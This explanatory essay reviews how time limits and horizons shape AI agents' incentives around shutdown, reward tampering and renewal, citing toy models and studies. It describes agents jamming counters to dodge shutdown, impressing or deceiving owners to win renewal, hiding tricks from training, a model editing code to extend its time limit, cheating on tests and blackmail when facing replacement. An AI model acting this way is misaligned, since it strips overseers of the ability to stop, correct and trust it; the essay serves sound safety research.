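Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind has no incentive to influence its reward function, under two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, other agents can read the reward function and will cooperate only with an agent that has a friendly one. The agent may then change its function to gain their cooperation. The result also depends on how the agent models an interruption. If it treats a pause as a change to its later actions, it can ignore the pause. If it treats the pause as a power cut, it includes the lost lids in its forecast and again has an incentive to avoid the pause.

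Ignoring changes to the reward function has practical drawbacks. The agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or tampering by others. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect the function or for the user to be able to change it. Developers may make this choice unintentionally when they pick a training method. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common method, may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of a related method, SARSA, may produce agents that take them into account.

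They also describe agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. It prepares for corrections instead of merely tolerating them, but it may dismiss a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, or press the user too hard for answers.

### Drift towards consistency

Krueger doubts that AI systems become more rational as a general rule as they become more capable. His doubt also bears on a narrower claim, that if inconsistent agents gain by rewriting themselves, capable agents will end up consistent whatever their designers intended. He thinks imperfectly rational agents sometimes try to become more rational, but there may be limits they cannot cross by their own efforts. For example, a classifier could get a perfect score by changing its test data so that every example belonged to one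 class, but in Krueger's experience such systems don't do this even when they have the opportunity. But he also recalls an agent without memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, so a limit that designers build in may not hold.

The case for drift is strongest for a sophisticated planner that can easily edit its objective and often faces choices its later selves would spoil, and much weaker for other agents. A naive planner doesn't expect its later selves to abandon its plan, so it sees no reason to bind them. A planner that cares only about the present step has no conflict with its later selves, and Krueger notes that it probably shouldn't build subagents, except incidentally. An agent may change its mind because its forecasts improve as a date approaches, and binding its better-informed later self would then be a mistake. Pressure towards consistency can come from engineers,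 who may choose consistent methods because they perform better. Agents may also become consistent by learning to cooperate across time steps, without rewriting their objectives.

An agent can become consistent without becoming more far-sighted. A rolling planner that freezes a 20-step window at step 0 counts only 19 more steps at step 1, and nothing in the argument implies that its horizon will lengthen. A hyperbolic discounter, however, does become more patient when it freezes its weights. An operator who expects an agent to resolve its own inconsistency therefore needs to know which weights the agent will have when it does.

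## Gaining more time or a longer horizon

Whether an agent has a reason to seek more time depends on whether its time limit is part of its objective. If its objective counts only what happens up to step 100, the agent gains nothing by running longer. If its objective also counts later steps but its owner plans to switch it off at step 100, the switch-off is like any other interruption, and the agent may gain by postponing it.

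### Limits in the objective and limits from outside

Suppose the lid machine earns 1 unit per step and its owner will switch it off permanently at step 100. The table shows how much a 20-step delay of the shutdown is worth to the machine at step k.

| Objective | k = 0 | k = 50 | k = 90 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, m = 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed deadline, m = 150 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
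| Rolling horizon, H = 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 7.7 | 12.2 |

The machine with m = 100 would not give up any lids for the extra time, while the one with m = 150 would give up as many as 20 at any point. The rolling planner and the geometric discounter have little to gain at first, but more as step 100 approaches. If each attempt to get the extension uses 1 unit and has a one-in-ten chance of working, the m = 150 machine tries from the start, the rolling planner from step 91 and the geometric discounter from step 96. With steady reward, an agent becomes easier to stop as a deadline in its objective approaches, but it can become harder to stop as an external limit approaches.

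An agent might also extend the period its objective covers. Suppose that at step 80 the m = 100 machine could rewrite its objective to count lids up to step 150. At step 90 it will be able to spend five steps overhauling its press, which would yield 10 extra lids after step 100. With the longer objective, it would do the overhaul. Under its current objective, this would lose five lids and gain none, so the machine refuses the rewrite. It would even give up as many as five lids to stop its owner from making the change. A deadline in an agent's objective therefore gives the agent a reason to preserve that deadline, even when people decide that they set it too early.

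The lid machine with a shutdown timer has a much stronger reason to refuse extra time than to resist early shutdown. It loses at most 9 units if someone shuts it down early, but 1,000 units if its owner keeps it running past step 10. An owner who wants five more steps of stamping should let it shut down and then start a new run.

### Tampering with the clock

davidad argues that an optimal agent with a timer would not turn back its clock to gain more time, because it judges the change by its present objective and can predict what its later self would do with a wrong clock. If the lid machine sets its clock back by five steps, it will stamp through step 13 and try to shut down at step 14. Its present objective counts the 10 lids from steps 0 to 9 and subtracts 1,000 for still running at step 10, for a total of −990. If it leaves the clock alone, the total is 9.

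The same penalty gives the machine a reason to keep its clock accurate. If it assigns more than a 0.1% chance to the clock being one step slow, it does better to shut down a step early, because the expected loss from the 1,000-unit penalty is greater than the value of one more lid. Without a penalty, doubt about the time is a reason to shut down later, as it was for the broomstick whose clock might be fast.

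davidad's argument depends on the objective referring to the true time. Suppose instead that the machine earns 1 unit per step while a counter reads less than 10, and loses 1,000 units if it is running when the counter reads 10. It can jam the counter by giving up one step of work. The counter then never reaches 10, so the penalty never applies, however large the designer makes it. If the owner would not step in until step 600, jamming the counter at step 0 is worth 599 units instead of 9. The machine's stake in avoiding permanent shutdown at step 1 also rises, from 8 units to 599. Such an objective has no fixed deadline, because nothing in it refers to a set time.

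Training may not determine which of these objectives a system learns. If the counter always works during training, a system that tracks the counter earns the same reward as one that tracks the time, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in CoinRun. Designers could separate the two objectives by making the counter fail in some training runs and scoring those runs with a clock that the system cannot reach. davidad warns more broadly that training methods that only approximate the best policy may produce a system that pursues a goal with no time limit when it meets situations unlike those in its training.

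### Running the agent again

People can carry out a long project with a short time limit on each run. After each run, they stop the agent, deliberate, and either end the project or start another run. They can also shorten the runs as agents become more dangerous. But if an agent values the next run, it has a reason to influence whether people start it.

Suppose the lid machine stamps nine lids per run, and its owner starts another run half the time. The machine can raise this probability to 80% by using two steps to impress the owner. The next table shows the expected number of lids if the machine never does this, and if it does so in the present run and in every later run that is followed by a counted run.

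| Runs the machine counts | Only stamps | Impresses its owner | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one | 9 | 7 | Only stamp |
| This one and the next | 13.5 | 14.2 | Impress |
| All of them | 18 | 35 | Impress |

For the machine that counts every run, the probability of renewal works like a discount factor applied once per run. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the effective horizon from two runs to five. The machine also has more to lose from a permanent shutdown at the start of a run, with 35 units at stake if it counts every run, compared with 9 if it counts only that one. Its owner may benefit if the machine impresses people by making better lids, but the machine has just as much reason to hide cracks in the lids if that would work equally well.

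davidad supports stopping and deliberating between runs, provided that the pause also stops any learning signal from flowing back from the later run to the earlier one. In training, rewards adjust the behaviour that led to them. If lids stamped in the second run also reinforced what the machine did in the first, training would teach it to seek renewal, even if nobody had written an objective that counted more than one run.

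Meeting this condition removes one cause of the problem, but a system might still come to value later runs. Much of the discussion concerns *reward seekers*, AI systems that pursue the reward itself instead of the task it is meant to encourage. *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates models that seek reward only in the current episode from models that seek it over all time. It counts models of the second kind as schemers if they play along with training to gain power later.

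Researchers are still working out how often training produces reward seekers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for them by teaching a model that its grader favors one behavior and that another authority, such as the user or the law, calls for another, then checking which one the model tries to satisfy. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

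The scope of a reward seeker's goal determines how it treats renewal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* points out that an agent that does not value future episodes loses nothing by being withdrawn from use, so it has no reason to hide misbehaviour to get another run. But a model may start out with a broader goal, because the text it learns from usually describes an AI as a single thing with one name. It may then care about reward for every run of the same model.

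Training can correct this if episodes affect one another. For example, developers may ask a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any tricks it used in an earlier one, and reward it for honesty. A model that cares about later episodes may hide a trick so that it keeps working, and then score worse on the confession. If episodes are completely isolated, caring about later ones never lowers the model's score, so training doesn't remove this tendency. Fully isolating episodes is therefore a poor way to meet davidad's condition. It would be better to let them affect each other and reward each one only for its own results.

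A model that cares about later episodes may also learn to hide this during training. The post tentatively gives a 55% chance that a near-future reward seeker will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it will care about later episodes and hide it, and a 20% chance that it will care about later episodes without hiding it. These are one writer's estimates, and they assume the system is a reward seeker.

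Developers who keep the versions that impress them and discard the rest can favour agents that seek renewal, even if no reward from later runs is credited to earlier ones. Notes that one run leaves for the next can also pass on a longer-term goal. An operator who wants each run to be independent has to limit these notes, which makes the agent less useful on a long project.

The Open Agency Architecture, davidad's sketch of a system of short-lived agents, includes this kind of renewal at two levels. People decide whether to redeploy the main agents, which in turn decide whether to redeploy the narrower agents that work for them. A main agent that considers only what happens during its own few days has a reason to renew any helper that is useful within that time, even if the helper will cause trouble afterwards. Human review therefore needs to cover the helpers too.

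Dividing the work also affects how much an agent can gain in one run. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the danger from an agent that seeks reward only in its current episode depends on how big it believes the episode is. An agent told to advance AI in general may have both the time and the motive to undermine its operators, while one with a small research question and a small budget has less of both. However, many agents with separate tasks cooperate less well on the overall project. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers agents that care only about the return on a single action, which might be less likely to attempt a takeover.

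### The button and the next episode

An agent that values only its own episode may still act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that earns 1 unit in the current episode and loses 10 in the next. An agent should press it if it counts only the current episode, but not if it counts both. Not pressing the button resembles deceiving one's trainers, since both give up reward now for more reward later. Designers who want to rule out deception would therefore like an agent that reliably presses it.

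But if the agent in every episode presses, each gains 1 unit from its own press and loses 10 from the previous agent's press, for a net of −9. If none of them presses, each gets 0. Every agent would therefore gain 9 units from a deal in which it refrains if and only if the previous agent refrained.

The agents may not need to communicate to reach this deal. If they all reason alike, an agent that refrains can infer that the previous one probably refrained too. This reasoning is called *superrationality*. Suppose that refraining raises by x the agent's estimate of the probability that the previous agent refrained. Refraining then looks better whenever 10x is greater than 1, so the agent is indifferent when x is only 10 percentage points.

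Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The previous agent has already made its choice, and the present agent gets 1 unit more by pressing, whatever that choice was. *Causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by its effects, therefore recommends pressing. Designers still have to consider both kinds of reasoning, since they may not know which one a trained system uses. In a series of renewed runs, each agent might cooperate by weakening the off-switch a little for the next.

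Uncertainty about the time can produce the same behaviour without any cooperation. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 unit now but takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in might be one of those agents, so it does better not to press if it thinks the probability of this is above 10%. If every step seems equally likely, the probability is 9% in a series of 1,100 steps, so it presses, and 17% in a series of 1,200 steps, so it refrains. A reliable clock would solve this problem. An agent may also be unsure whether it is in training or deployment, and it may behave deceptively in training because it has so much to gain if it is deployed.

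In another of the post's examples, an agent has a STOP button, which ends the whole series of episodes and earns it 1 unit. It also has a DEFERENCE button, which gives 10 units to the agent in the previous episode and takes 1 unit from the present one. An agent that values only its own episode should press STOP. But it might suspect that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Pressing DEFERENCE could then improve its chances of existing, so it would turn down a shutdown that its own objective rewards.

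The post suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory", which would never make deals of this kind, never doubt which agent they are, and never turn themselves into agents that do either. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent using it may foresee that it would gain more in future if it could make such deals, and rewrite itself so that it can. A short horizon is also not enough by itself, because an agent's goal for the current episode could be "do not press the button".

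One commenter on the post is more hopeful about current training methods because they reinforce individual actions. A reward seeker that meets situations like these in training should therefore learn to press the button. Selecting among whole policies could instead favour policies whose runs help one another. The commenter still doubts that designers could stop an agent from changing how it makes decisions, since long-term values seem likely to prevail if the agent reflects for long enough.

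### Rewards that arrive after the run

People or AI systems far in the future might also try to influence an agent with a short horizon. In the February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that some reward-seekers would respond to such influence. Whoever eventually holds power could reward AI systems for having helped them, using very few resources. They would not have to contact the systems beforehand, because a capable system could predict the offer.

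A fixed deadline may not prevent this if the objective refers to a score that someone can change later. Suppose one lid machine maximizes the number of lids it stamps in steps 0 to 9, and another maximizes the score its record will eventually show for those steps. Either machine can give up one lid to leave the workshop door open for an intruder, who might later take over and add 100 units to the record. The first machine has no reason to do this, because nobody can later change how many lids it stamped. The second leaves the door open if it thinks the intruder is more than 1% likely to add the units, because its score can still change after step 9.

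A future power could also influence a short-horizon agent by running many simulations of the agent's present situation and rewarding the simulated agents that help that power. This is sometimes called *anthropic capture*. An agent that thinks it may be in one of these simulations has a reason to help, and the reward can arrive before its run ends. The hopeful reply to *Open Problems with Myopia* makes an exception for this risk, because the simulated incentives would probably match those the agent met in training, so training would do little to make it ignore them.

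Developers can compete with such offers if the agent is easy to satisfy. Suppose the record can show at most 10 units, and the developers reliably give 9.9 to any machine that appears to cooperate. An intruder can then add only 0.1 units, which is not worth a risk of more than 1% of ending up with nothing. Redwood Research calls this *satiating* the agent and expects it to work only for a time. A sufficiently capable agent may decide that taking control would secure its reward more reliably than trusting people to keep providing it. The agent also has to believe the developers' promises, and an agent that learns from experience may stop believing them if it finds that the developers have lied.

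Another proposal is to train several copies of a system in situations that look identical, but with reward functions written by different people, and to deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own function. The aim is a system that responds to its developers' incentives and ignores everyone else's. Some reward seekers may not need this training because they care too little about the distant future to be influenced by a reward that is years away.

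## How trained systems behave near a limit

The agents discussed so far have objectives that someone wrote down. The horizon a trained system learns depends on the rewards its developers choose and on what they decide happens when a training run reaches its time limit.

### Three learners on a small grid

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, from 2017, tested three Q-learning agents, all with γ = 0.99, on a grid with two goals. The goal in the top right corner is worth 50 units and the one in the bottom left is worth 20. Moving subtracts 1 unit, and staying in place subtracts nothing. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal.

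| Learner | Knows the time left | Value it gives to whatever follows a time-out | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Zero | Head for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Time-aware | Yes | Zero | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapping | No | Its own estimate for the cell it has reached | Head for the goal worth more |

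The difference comes from how each learner updates its estimates. After a move, it adjusts the value of the cell it left towards a target, which is normally

reward + γ × estimated value of the next cell.

When the agent reaches a goal, no further reward follows, so the learning target is just the reward for that step. The designer has to decide whether the same rule applies when time runs out.

The standard learner treats a time-out as a real ending, but it can't tell when one is coming. Take a cell two moves from the 50-unit goal. The next cell is worth 49, so the target is usually −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. One time in three, time runs out first and the target is −1. The learner averages these to about 31, so it always moves toward the goal, even with one step left, when moving can only lose one unit. The time-aware learner keeps a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining,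 so it learns to stay put in that case. The bootstrapping learner applies the normal update rule even at a time-out, so its values don't reflect the time limit.

With the same grid, rewards and three-step episodes, one learner therefore acquires a fixed deadline and another acquires an endless geometric horizon.

The researchers found the same contrast in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. A time-aware version trained in 300-step episodes learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen over if the run had continued. A bootstrapping version trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

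In another of their tasks, the agent can jump once to gain 1 unit, but then loses 1 unit at every later step. A time-aware agent learns to wait and jump on the last step. This agent is a trained counterpart of the lid machine that ruins its press just before its deadline.

The 2017 experiments also come close to measuring a stake. In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent's estimate of its future reward fell steadily as the limit approached, while the standard agent's estimate stayed level. These patterns match the earlier arithmetic for a deadline and a constant horizon, respectively. But the researchers measured only these estimates and did not test whether the agents would resist interruption.

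The choice of rule also matters when an operator stops a training run early. If developers record the stop as an ending with no further reward, the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to stops, as the warehouse robot did with rain. If they fill in the agent's estimate of the reward that would have followed, the stop doesn't lower the value of what came before, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid it. However, filling in the estimate at every time-out also teaches the agent to value future reward as if the task never ended. An agent that can plan might then work out that being stopped would reduce its reward.

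### Length limits in language-model training

A language model ends its answer by producing an end marker, so it partly controls how long its episode lasts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to keep answers short during training. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff in successive rounds. DAPO penalizes answers more the further they exceed a limit. LCPO states a target length in the prompt, which makes the model time-aware in the sense used above.

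*FrogNano* (2026) gives exact rewards for a small coding agent. They depend on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the agent writes:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and finished within N tokens | 1 |
| Correct and finished after n tokens, with n above N | 1 − α ln(n/N) |
| Correct, but cut off by a limit on time, turns or length | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | 0 |

The designers choose α, which sets how severe the length penalty is. An agent with a correct solution can gain up to half a unit by finishing before the cutoff. An agent without one loses nothing by using its whole budget, and would gain from a longer budget if the extra time let it find a solution. The same training can therefore encourage an agent to finish early in one run and give it a reason to want more time in another.

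An early case of a system extending its own limit came in 2024 from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Its AI Scientist used language models to write and run machine-learning experiments. When some experiments hit their time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit may have been in a file that the system's task was to edit, in which case the change looks more like a programmer adjusting a setting than an agent escaping a control. The case still shows why operators should keep any limit they rely on where the agent can't edit it.

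### Finishing too early

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, showed the opposite tendency. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks can fill it. Cognition reported that the model managed this window in unexpected ways. According to *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), the company had to rewrite its coding agent, Devin, because the model kept track of its context length and summarized its work aggressively near the end of the window.

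*The model that learned to worry* describes Cognition's finding that the model took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was almost full. The model gave precise estimates of the room it had left, but they were consistently too low. To predict such a model's behaviour, an operator therefore needs to know what limit the model believes it has, which may differ from the real one.

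Engineers at Anthropic saw the same behaviour and called it "context anxiety". Summarizing the earlier conversation so that the same agent could carry on wasn't enough to fix it, but clearing the context window and passing written notes to a fresh agent worked. The behaviour largely disappeared when they moved to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later described the resets as "dead weight".

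An agent that gets credit for completed work is likely to rush if it thinks it will soon be cut off. Rewards like *FrogNano*'s could encourage this, though nobody has shown that they caused it here. None of these accounts mentions the model trying to enlarge its window or prevent a reset. Rushing makes the model less reliable, but the next model didn't do it, which suggests that it isn't a general feature of capable agents.

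### A representation of desperation

Research has also examined what happens inside Sonnet 4.5 under pressure. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked the model to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They used its internal activity on these stories to calculate a direction, or vector, for each emotion. They could then measure how active a vector was, or add it artificially to see how the model's behaviour changed. They stress that these representations don't imply that the model feels anything.

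In one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active and the "happy" vector became less active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks to finish. This is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how the "desperate" vector changes as a budget runs down.

The evidence that the vector affects behaviour is much stronger. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when they amplified it by the same amount. Amplifying it sometimes led the model to cheat without any sign of desperation in its text.

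They also tested an earlier version of the model in a fictional company where it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive in charge. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without intervention, in 72% when they slightly amplified the "desperate" vector, and in none when they slightly suppressed it. A shrinking budget might therefore activate this representation and make a model more likely to resist interruption, but nobody has tested that whole chain. To test it, an experimenter would have to vary the budget and measure both the vector's activation and the model's resistance.

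*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* reports an informal test of 250 requests to the same model. When told that it had about 500 tokens left, a limit that was not enforced, the model still answered every request correctly, as it did in the control group, but wrote about 35% less planning relative to its code. A hidden cap of 250 tokens cut off 82% of answers, and only 56% were correct.

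A model can't be under pressure from a limit it doesn't know about, so the post is wrong to treat the failures under hidden caps as a sign of pressure. The grid experiment offers a simpler explanation. An agent can plan for a limit it knows about, but otherwise it carries on as usual until it is cut off.

### Deadlines in a simulated crisis

Some behaviour near a limit is more alarming than rushed code. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 with a stated deadline and nine open-ended. Payne scored each action on an escalation scale, where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 means threatening a strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 means full strategic nuclear war.

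GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn, which the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. The median for Claude Sonnet 4 was about 850 in both kinds of game.

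One explanation is that restraint is useful because of how opponents respond later, so it is less useful when no later turn counts. If so, the final strike resembles the robot's photo finish. But Payne notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. Some of the deadline scenarios also involved the survival of a regime, which might justify more escalation at any time. Running each scenario with and without its deadline would largely separate these effects.

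### How language models weigh the future

Researchers have also tried to measure language models' discount weights, usually by asking them to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The results vary widely. *LLM economicus* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in small Qwen models. Using the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + k × delay in days), it put k below 0.005 for the models and at about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value after a delay of about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models.

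The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. The measurements also shift within a single study. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, a 4-billion-parameter model became more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. Such models might agree to a pause in advance and refuse it when it came. But as with the agent that was unsure of its own risk of shutdown, a curve measured at one moment can't show whether preferences will reverse. To find out, a researcher would have to offer a model the same choice at different dates.

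It is also unclear whose preferences these questions measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model said it had based its answer on "a model of common human decision-making". Models' explanations of themselves can be wrong, but if this one is right, the curve describes people's preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on behalf of a user, and separately tests whether they can apply an interest rate the user specifies. Neither approach shows how much a model values finishing its own task or continuing to run.

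*Utility Engineering* comes closer to testing responses to correction by asking models how they would regard futures in which their preferences had flipped. Larger models objected more to large changes, but the paper notes that this doesn't show they would actively resist.

Some models may not be able to reason about a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and stated a date by which the money had to be useful. When that date was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Among the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Adding a deadline to the instructions of a model that fails this test may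 have no useful effect.

### Shutdown with work left and with none

If an agent resists shutdown only to finish its task, it should stop resisting when the task is done. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested this with a version of the maths-problem experiment described earlier. In the original setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with a shutdown notice in only 7% of runs, though even looking around first counted as non-compliance. When the notice arrived after the model had submitted its answers, it complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

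Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to varying the amount of work left, and the result matches the prediction for an agent rewarded on completion. But it covers only two situations, and finishing the task also removes the conflict between the task and shutdown instructions. The clearer instructions mentioned earlier, which gave shutdown priority over the task, eliminated resistance while the work was still unfinished, even when the researchers told Gemini it would be wiped and replaced.

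Readers of the post disagreed about what this means. One commenter argued that the models recognized that staying on would help with their task but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. A reply distinguished this narrow reasoning ("shutdown would stop this task") from a general tendency to stay on that training might produce. The results fit the narrow reasoning well. They don't rule out a general tendency, but an agent that had one should still resist shutdown somewhat after finishing its task.

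Thorstad adds that the problem in the original study came mostly from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task.

### The missing experiment

No known study varies how much time an agent has left and measures whether it resists interruption. The claim that a deadline makes an agent easier to correct therefore rests on theory.

The cleanest test would use small agents whose horizons the researchers control. Each agent could earn 1 unit of reward per step on a grid. One group would be time-aware, with a limit at step 100. A second would bootstrap at time-outs, with γ = 0.95, and a third would always count the next 20 steps. At a random step, a signal would warn of a permanent shutdown, and the agent could give up some reward for a chance of preventing it. The training would have to treat these shutdowns as real endings, or the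 agents would never learn that a shutdown loses them future reward.

Researchers could vary the step and how much an agent must give up to resist, then find the most that each agent would give up at each step. That amount should fall as the limit approaches in the time-aware group and stay level in the other two. If it stayed level in all three, the agents would have learned to resist regardless of how much they would lose by being interrupted.

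A second test could give language-model agents the same half-finished task and change only the time remaining. Time left and work left usually shrink together, so the researchers would have to vary them separately. They should also vary three other conditions:

- whether the agent gets credit for each item or only for finishing
- whether work after the limit counts for nothing, or the limit is only when someone will switch the agent off
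- whether the shutdown is temporary or permanent.

Experiments on trained systems would need to record attempts to gain time separately from resistance to an early stop, because an external cutoff can make extra time more attractive even as the loss from stopping early shrinks.

An experiment comparing time limits needs instructions that leave room for non-compliance. Google DeepMind's results suggest that very clear instructions would produce full compliance at every limit. When the researchers told Gemini in advance to accept a shutdown, but didn't say that this took priority over the task, it complied immediately in 84% of runs. With that wording, if a shorter deadline halved non-compliance from 16% to 8%, about 255 runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

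Two other problems could distort the results. Models may act on a mistaken belief about how much time they have, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its context window, so the researchers should ask each model for its estimate. Models may also suspect a test. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini had advance warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. A comparison group could receive an equally sudden notice about something harmless, to show how much of the reaction is due to the shutdown itself.
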